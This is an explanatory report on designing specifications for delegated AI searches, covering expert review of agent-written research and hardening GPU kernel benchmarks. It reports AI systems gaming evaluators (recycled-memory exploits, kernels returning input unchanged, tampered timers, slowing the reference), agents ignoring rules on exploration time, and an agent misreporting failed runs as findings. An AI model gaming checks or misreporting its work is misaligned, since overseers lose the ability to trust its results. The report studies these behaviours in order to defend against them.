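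The judge asked for the best argument on one side, then how strong it was, and then whether a claim against it was true. The dispute narrowed to what a television programme had concluded about the material. A quotation settled this by showing that the presenters had built a small boat but doubted that the method would work for an aircraft carrier. Stuhlmüller gives no success rates and presents the questioning method as an experiment. It probably suits questions of fact better than questions of taste. Small questions could establish that a theorem is new, but it is harder to see how they could establish that the theorem is interesting.

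### Expert verdicts on AI research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how experts would judge research produced by AI. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving a new kind of data. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model calls, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

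The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the reasoning and the writing. They had no complaint about the engineering, since the agents had run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. They also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents gave up on those hypotheses too quickly. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, and never returned to any of them. The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas first, whereas Ecoffet and colleagues had worried about creativity that nobody could control.

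Each agent also had an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints. Its usual verdict was "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Because the AI reviewer saw only bad papers, the experiment can't show whether it would have recognised a good one. A principal who wants to use such a reviewer should first test it on a mix of good and bad papers written by people.

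The study was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have been biased against other approaches. The core research team discloses that it is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. In a second test on the question about tables, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in many of the same ways and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Why the agents failed is less certain. According to the team's essay in AI as Normal Technology, some co-authors think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they became stuck on early conclusions and could not use feedback.

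The choice of judges also affects the verdict. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a paper with a team of AI agents. Three failed along the way. Human and AI reviewers accepted the fourth at Agents4Science, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors. Even ordinary expert review is inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A principal who relies on expert taste should ask at least two experts to judge independently.

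Newer models have similar weaknesses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its overall index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious problem if a searcher ranks its own candidates, because it may discard a better human idea. Removing the names from the candidates may not be enough, since a model might still favour its own style.

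### What to fix when the goal is open

A principal who cannot define success can still specify how people will judge it. For a laboratory that gives an agent six days to find a promising research direction, the specification might include the following:

| Item | Entry in the specification |
|---|---|
| Who decides | Two named researchers, who judge separately before they talk |
| When | After a first day of rough drafts, and every two days after that |
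| What they see | Every idea so far, including rejected ones, with the size of each test and any failed runs |
| When to ask | When two readings of the task would lead to different experiments and a wrong guess would waste more than two hours |
| Changes of goal | The agent may propose one, but only the researchers can approve it |

The searcher should not decide when to stop exploring. Kirgis and colleagues made agents wait at least 48 hours before writing, but let a subagent waive this minimum by rating the exploration as sufficient. Both agents still committed to an approach early. If the original authors had seen the rejected hypotheses on the first day, they could have told the agents which ones deserved a better test.

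The record of failed runs lets the researchers check the agent's interpretation. In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on output that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who looked at the failed runs could have seen that the limit caused them.

The first day of rough drafts comes from a suggestion in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 16 professionals to specify a long task twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI. The participants gave colleagues a general direction, like a compass, and gave the AI detailed instructions, like railway tracks, because they expected it to "steamroll" through anything unclear. They wanted an AI that would question the task before starting. The researchers propose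 that an AI should produce rough drafts to help people discover what they want, and do a quick test run of the whole task to reveal hidden constraints.

Nobody ran these specifications, so the study shows what people expect from AI, not which instructions work. Detailed steps suit an open goal poorly, and a fixed workflow made Anthropic's research agents perform worse. Rules about reporting restrict the search much less. One participant wrote that the AI should report every day on its most interesting discovery, any obstacles, its plan for the next day and any change in its thinking, but could otherwise explore as widely as it liked. The software that runs the agent should enforce these reports, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested acknowledged rules about exploration time and later ignored them.

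### When to ask

A question is worth asking when the answer could change what the searcher does and the expected gain outweighs the burden of interrupting someone. In the lamp example, the searcher could ask whether it matters if the lamp is too hot to touch. If heat doesn't matter, the searcher returns lamp C, which is then worth about 4.5 on average; otherwise it keeps lamp A, worth about 2.8. The two answers are equally likely, so asking raises the expected value from 2.8 to 3.6. The searcher should ask unless the burden of the interruption is greater than about 0.9. Asking whether the manufacturer prefers simplicity or lightness is worth less. If the answer were lightness, the searcher would gain 2 by returning lamp B instead of A, but the chance of that answer is only 12%, so the expected gain is about 0.24.

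Aletheia could have avoided many of its 50 correct answers to misinterpreted Erdős problems by asking which definition of a term was intended. But a searcher may not notice that a term has more than one meaning. The principal can help by requiring it to restate the task in its own words and list its assumptions before it starts. For small ambiguities, the searcher can choose a reading, record it and continue, so that the principal can correct it at the next checkpoint.

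### Changing the goal during a search

The principal's idea of success may change as results come in, and the model of repeated updates to a proxy gives one reason to allow this. But a searcher should not change the goal on its own. When the agent working on tables failed to build a detector, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. One reviewer called this "a huge leap". The experiments could justify giving up on six approaches but not a claim about all possible approaches, because if one approach in five worked, six chosen independently at random would still all fail about 26% of the time. The agent was also not allowed to stop without writing a paper, which may have encouraged it to change the question.

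After an approved change, how to treat earlier results depends on whether the principal changed a preference or a factual claim. If the manufacturer sees lamp C and decides that a hot lamp is acceptable after all, C can become the winner. The searcher should also recheck the rejected lamps, since some may be good under the new goal, and a preference model should no longer use comparisons in which heat decided the choice.

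If a laboratory changes its hypothesis after seeing the data, however, it needs a new confirmatory experiment. Redefining success can also make an old result look better than it was, as in the dispute over whether the A-Lab's materials were "novel". The log should therefore record each version of the goal with its date, the reason for the change, and the results the principal had seen by then. The principal also needs to keep part of the budget for the work that follows a change of goal. If the researchers change direction on the fifth of six days, the agent may have time to re-examine old candidates but not to run a new confirmatory experiment.

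## Testing a specification before launch: a GPU kernel search

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one numerical operation on a graphics processor. The principal usually has a slower version that already gives the right answers, so success looks much easier to define than it does for a research direction or an elegant lamp. The obvious first draft of the task is "same output as the reference, as fast as possible", but searchers have satisfied that wording in many ways that saved no time. UW SyFI's *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (2026) observes that the work is moving from writing specialised code to defining what "correct" and "fast" mean.

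One example is ReLU, an operation that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The reference implementation is one line of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The input is a table of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, and the processor is an Nvidia H200.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that had searched for faster kernels on 250 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark developed at Stanford University. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system translated PyTorch code into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its processors, and then ran an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed the kernel.

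The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52× on those. Lange and colleagues advertised speed-ups of up to 381× for one operation and 147× for another, and these larger figures attracted more attention.

Outside users could not confirm the speed-ups. One of them, the Twitter user main_horse, helped establish that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluator, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In a statement a few days after the launch, Sakana apologised, added that the system could also exploit flaws in the tasks, and promised a revised paper. Halfacree (2025) reproduces the statement in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

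Sakana knew this could happen. It had already discarded some early results because the system reused output from a previous PyTorch run. It had also tested its best kernels on a range of inputs and looked for exploitative code, but it did not find the flaw.

*Kevin* (2025), which trains a model on the same tasks, explains a fault of this kind in KernelBench. The evaluator ran the reference immediately before the candidate. When the candidate allocated memory for its output, it could receive the block that the reference had just released, which still held the right answers. A kernel that computed only part of the output would then pass. Running the candidate before the reference removes the problem.

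In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13×. The average fell to 1.49× after they excluded more than 80 faulty tasks. A language model made most of these exclusions by judging the reference implementation inefficient, so the lower figure may leave out some legitimate gains.

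Some of the inflated results came from kernels with correct output. In one task, the reference reduced many values to a single number and then applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The share of a single number is always 1, so a kernel that output 1 directly ran 124 times as fast. In another task, the reference did a full matrix multiplication with a matrix that is zero everywhere off its diagonal, and a kernel that skipped the zeros ran 51 times as fast. Someone who used that slow code in practice would welcome the second speedup, but neither result shows that the system writes fast kernels. No correctness test could have caught these results, because the fault was in the principal's choice of reference.

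### Gains that survived stricter checks

KernelBench's correctness tests were also too weak. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) took three generated kernels for each single-operation task, used a language model to look for flaws and write tests that would expose them, and checked those tests by hand. The benchmark had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%. Among other gaps, its tests never varied the shape of the inputs or their layout in memory.

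A year later, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, tested seven newer models with two changes to the evaluator. They turned on PyTorch's fast mode for matrix multiplication, which KernelBench had run without, although enabling it takes one line of code. The standard test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, and they added copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The best model's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times, so its kernels were slower on average than the code they were meant to replace.

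The models wrote each kernel without feedback, so a search might achieve more than this result. The same model averaged 1.63× on chains of several operations in a 16-bit number format, where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default. The two corrections also caught different problems. The faster baseline alone substantially changed the results on 21.2% of tasks, the extra inputs alone on 11.6%, and both on only 2.4%.

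The negative inputs exposed a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 with a reported speed-up of 374×. When the input had exactly the shape used in the test, the kernel returned it unchanged, which is correct when every number is positive. For any other shape it ran a real kernel, so it would have passed tests with other shapes.

### The hardware's speed limit

A principal could have rejected the 374× without any extra test inputs. A kernel cannot finish before the processor has done the arithmetic and moved the data, so its running time is at least

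T_min = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

The ReLU input contains 4,096 × 393,216 = 1,610,612,736 numbers of four bytes each, or 6.44 GB. The kernel has to read every number and write a result for it, which moves 12.88 GB. An H200 moves at most 4.8 TB per second, so this takes at least

12.88 GB / 4,800 GB per second = 2.68 milliseconds.

Comparing each number with zero takes far less time than moving it, so memory speed sets the limit. A real speed-up of 374× would require PyTorch to have taken at least 374 × 2.68 ms, or about one second. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's developers at Stanford Scaling Intelligence, gives 6.97 ms for its ReLU task on an H100, which has slower memory than the H200. If PyTorch took that long on the H200, the largest possible speed-up would be 6.97/2.68, or 2.6×.

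For other operations, arithmetic is the limit. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. The 137 billion arithmetic operations take at least 0.138 ms at the processor's peak rate, while moving the data takes only 0.029 ms, so the lower bound on the runtime is the larger figure, 0.138 ms.

This check catches only extreme claims, since a false speed-up of 2× on the ReLU task would pass. A searcher can also get a time below the bound without cheating. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose correct output is zero for every input, so a kernel can return zeros and be right. The bound doesn't account for such shortcuts because the formula is based on the full computation. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a kernel benchmark from Nvidia, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) therefore treat any time below the bound as a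 reason to audit both the kernel and the bound.

### Submissions with a known verdict

Before the search starts, the principal can test the evaluator by submitting answers whose correct verdict they already know.

| Submission | Expected outcome | What another outcome reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answer: a kernel that reserves memory for its output and writes nothing | The evaluator rejects it | Old results remain in memory, or the correct output is all zeros |
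| Known good answer: a plain ReLU kernel written by an engineer | The evaluator accepts it | The tolerance is too strict, or a rule forbids something legitimate |
| The reference, timed against itself | A speed-up of 1.00, give or take the noise | The timing favours whichever program runs first or second |
| A good kernel that does all its work twice | About half the speed | The timer misses some of the work |
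| Known bad answer: a kernel that returns its input | The evaluator rejects it | The test inputs contain no negative numbers |
| Known bad answer: a kernel that rounds every number to 16 bits | The evaluator rejects it | The tolerance is too loose |
| Impossible result: a correct output with a reported time of 0.02 ms | The evaluator holds it for an audit | Nothing compares times with the hardware limit |

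The original KernelBench would have failed several of these tests. Submitting the empty answer straight after a run of the reference would have exposed the recycled memory. The empty answer is worth submitting several times, because leftover memory varies from run to run. The evaluator can also fill the output block with a wrong value before each candidate runs.

The 16-bit test shows why the tolerance depends on the operation. Zhang and colleagues accept errors of up to 0.001. Rounding a number between 0 and 1 to the common 16-bit format changes it by at most 0.00024, so a ReLU kernel whose output lost half its digits this way would pass. ReLU never needs to round, so the principal can demand exact equality for it.

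A test of an operation that adds up many numbers should allow a tolerance rather than require exact equality, because a fast kernel adds the numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits. Zhang and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.001 because they expected errors of about 0.0006 from this source. Lin and colleagues instead measure the error by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs, then add a margin of 25% to the tolerance it needs.

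Tasks that finish too quickly also distort the timing. KernelBench's original ReLU task took 0.013 ms, so the fixed delay of starting any kernel could hide the difference between a fast kernel and a slow one. Stanford Scaling Intelligence enlarged the inputs so that most tasks take between 1 and 15 ms.

### A system that looks for unintended passes

These submissions cover only the flaws the principal has thought of. To find others, the principal can have a separate AI system attack the evaluator. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tried this on 1,968 computer tasks from five benchmarks and found that models could pass 16% of them without doing the work.

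In their remedy, an attacker tries to pass the evaluation without solving the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the evaluator to block the trick. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stands only if the solver still passes. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. On KernelBench, this reduced the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0%. The success rate of a stronger model than the one used in the loop, attacking without hints, fell from 76% to 0%.

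The results were weaker on a set of 77 varied computer tasks, where the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. KernelBench's tasks share one evaluator, so repairing it for one task protects them all. A principal with a single task and a single evaluator is closer to the KernelBench case.

The attacker should see the evaluator's source code, even if the searcher will not. In one KernelBench task, an attacker with the code noticed that it could slow down the reference instead of speeding up its own kernel, and reported a speed-up of 93,862×. None of 49 attempts without the code found this exploit, but a stronger searcher might.

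The solver needs as much care as the attacker. For KernelBench, Zhong, Segal and colleagues used only the reference as the honest solution to save money. The reference never loads custom CUDA code, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking a standard loading method that legitimate kernels need. Including two or three known good answers written in different styles would have caught this.

### A short pilot

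The last test is to run the real search briefly and have an engineer read the best results. Lin and colleagues ran an AI optimiser on every problem they were considering for their benchmark, and dropped the ones with ambiguous definitions that it could exploit for high scores.

Across that work, their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was computing in a less precise number format than the task required. Another 134 submissions altered the timing functions, 100 moved work to where the timer did not measure it, and 67 stored the right answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing. If each candidate independently had a 14.5% chance of containing an exploit, a pilot of 20 candidates would include at least one exploit about 96% of the time. An exploit that occurs once in 500 candidates would appear in only about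 4% of such pilots, so finding none in a pilot is weak evidence that rare exploits are absent.

The engineer should be able to explain where each gain comes from and roughly how large it should be. Zhang and colleagues describe a genuine 8.5× speed-up on GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. PyTorch had run seven separate kernels, each reading and writing all the data, and the new kernel did everything in one pass. Cutting the memory traffic to about a seventh accounts for most of the gain. The 374× figure for ReLU has no such explanation, because PyTorch already computes ReLU in one pass.

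Reading the code is still useful after the evaluator has improved. After Zhang and colleagues applied their stricter checks, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed them and agreed that six were suspect. People then cleared two and confirmed that the other four were exploits.

If the pilot exposes a flaw, the principal should repair the evaluator and submit all the known answers again, since a repair can break something that worked. They should also discard or rescore every candidate from the pilot. Otherwise the search may start from a kernel that scored high because of the old flaw.

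### The final specification

The problem statement now includes the purpose, which helps the searcher decide cases the other clauses don't cover: "Write a kernel that applies ReLU to 32-bit numbers on an H200 in less time than PyTorch takes. It will replace PyTorch's ReLU in our application, so it must be right for every input the application can send." The other clauses follow. Their budget and 5% margin are examples, which a principal would set according to what a faster kernel is worth.

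| Clause | Failure it prevents | How it is checked | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline:** the fastest existing version, with PyTorch's fast settings on | A large gain over needlessly slow code | An engineer tunes the baseline before launch | Any idea borrowed from the baseline |
| **Input shapes:** correct for every shape the application uses; speed counts only at 4,096 × 393,216 | A kernel that works for one shape only | Tests on ten shapes, including very small and uneven ones | Special code for the main shape |
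| **Input values:** positive, negative, zero, very large and very small | Returning the input unchanged | Each test includes all five kinds | Any method that is right for all of them |
| **Tolerance:** exact equality with PyTorch's output | Rounding to fewer digits | Comparison of every number | The order in which the kernel handles the numbers |
| **Output:** a new block of memory; the input stays unchanged | Recycled answers and damaged data | The evaluator fills the block with wrong values first and compares the input before and after | The layout of temporary data |
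| **Held-out inputs:** new random values for every test | Memorised answers | The evaluator draws them after it receives the kernel | Unlimited tests on the searcher's own inputs |
| **Timing:** the mean of three trials of 50 runs, after 10 warm-up runs, at a fixed clock speed | Lucky runs and work outside the timer | A separate process clears the cache, waits for all work to finish and keeps the timer out of reach | How the kernel divides its work within the processor |
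| **Hardware limit:** any time below 2.68 ms goes to an audit | Impossible speed-ups | Automatic comparison | Every time at or above the limit |
| **Libraries:** CUDA and whatever the application already includes; readable source code only | New dependencies and hidden machine code | A scan of the code, then a reader | Any permitted library function |
| **Memory:** no more than PyTorch uses at its peak | A fast kernel that crashes a full processor | The evaluator records peak use | Any trade-off below that level |
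| **Access:** the searcher sends kernels to the evaluator and reaches nothing else | Changes to the tests, the timer or other machines | Permissions and a closed network | Everything in the searcher's own workspace |
| **Budget:** 200 candidates, $1,000 and 24 hours on one processor | Open-ended spending and endless retries | The evaluator counts submissions and the billing service enforces the cap | How the searcher spends it |
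| **Stopping rule:** stop at 2.95 ms, after 100 candidates without a gain, or when the budget ends | Paying for gains that are too small to matter | The software that runs the search applies the rule | Restarts and changes of strategy before then |
| **Reports:** the searcher may report a faulty test or an impossible task without penalty | Exploiting a fault because no other option exists | A person reads each report | When to report |
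| **Acceptance:** at least 5% faster in new timing runs, and correct inside the application | Gains from noise, or gains that vanish in use | Trials of the three best kernels, then an engineer reads the winner | The kernel's design |

Several of these clauses depend on the principal's purpose. KernelBench counts a call to a ready-made library as cheating because the benchmark measures whether models can write kernels. A principal who only wants a faster program should welcome a faster library call. Zhang and colleagues point out that writing code for one input shape is also a normal optimisation. But when Lange and colleagues tried their optimised kernels on new shapes, some lost much of their advantage. A principal whose inputs vary should therefore score speed over several shapes.

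The first draft did not mention memory use, which the memory clause covers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 28% of the best model's kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. On a GPU whose memory is nearly full, such a kernel could stop the whole application.

Strict timing rules also exclude some legitimate kernels. Lin and colleagues forbid kernels from using several parallel queues because agents had hidden work in them, even though legitimate programs use them too. They accept this loss because large kernels seldom gain much from extra queues. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another type of processor, also makes protection against such tricks part of its specification, but states the requirement more generally. It gives credit for speed only when the evaluator can attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel.

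The acceptance trial runs the kernel in the application because testing it alone can miss failures that occur there. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI system and measures the system's response time and accuracy. In that setting, work hidden from a kernel timer either delays the response or produces wrong answers. Testing the full system takes longer than testing one kernel, so it makes sense to reserve it for the finalists.

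The stopping rule uses a threshold of 2.95 ms because that is within 10% of the fastest time the hardware allows, so further search can gain little. The allowance of 100 candidates without improvement is deliberately generous. The typical run in the evolutionary searches that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded reached its best score about halfway through its budget on programming problems and about three-quarters of the way through on mathematical ones. Stopping at the first long plateau would probably have missed some of those late gains. A larger budget also gives the searcher more chances to find a flaw to exploit. *KernelGenBench* (2026) intercepted 13 shortcuts when models had one attempt at each task and 30 when they had five.

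### Clauses that carry over to other tasks

The clauses on the baseline, held-out inputs, access, budget, stopping and reports apply to almost any delegated search, with different numbers. Those on cache clearing, clock speed and peak memory are useful only for programs whose speed matters. The tolerance has to be reconsidered for each search, because it depends on how much error the operation or instrument itself produces.

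In other searches, theory can limit the result as the hardware does here. The known optimal curve set the limit in AlphaEvolve's triangle problem, and a battery cannot store more energy than its chemistry allows. A drug or a research idea may have no such limit, and the principal then has to rely more on replication and on people reading the results.

Submissions with a known correct verdict can test an evaluator even when it is a person or a language model. Someone who wants a Lean proof can submit a file with the proof missing, an old theorem with a sound proof, and an easier theorem in place of the intended one. A chemist can run known inactive compounds through a scoring model and check whether any score well. A laboratory that uses a model to judge research ideas can test it on old ideas whose outcomes are known, preferably obscure ones the model will not recognise.
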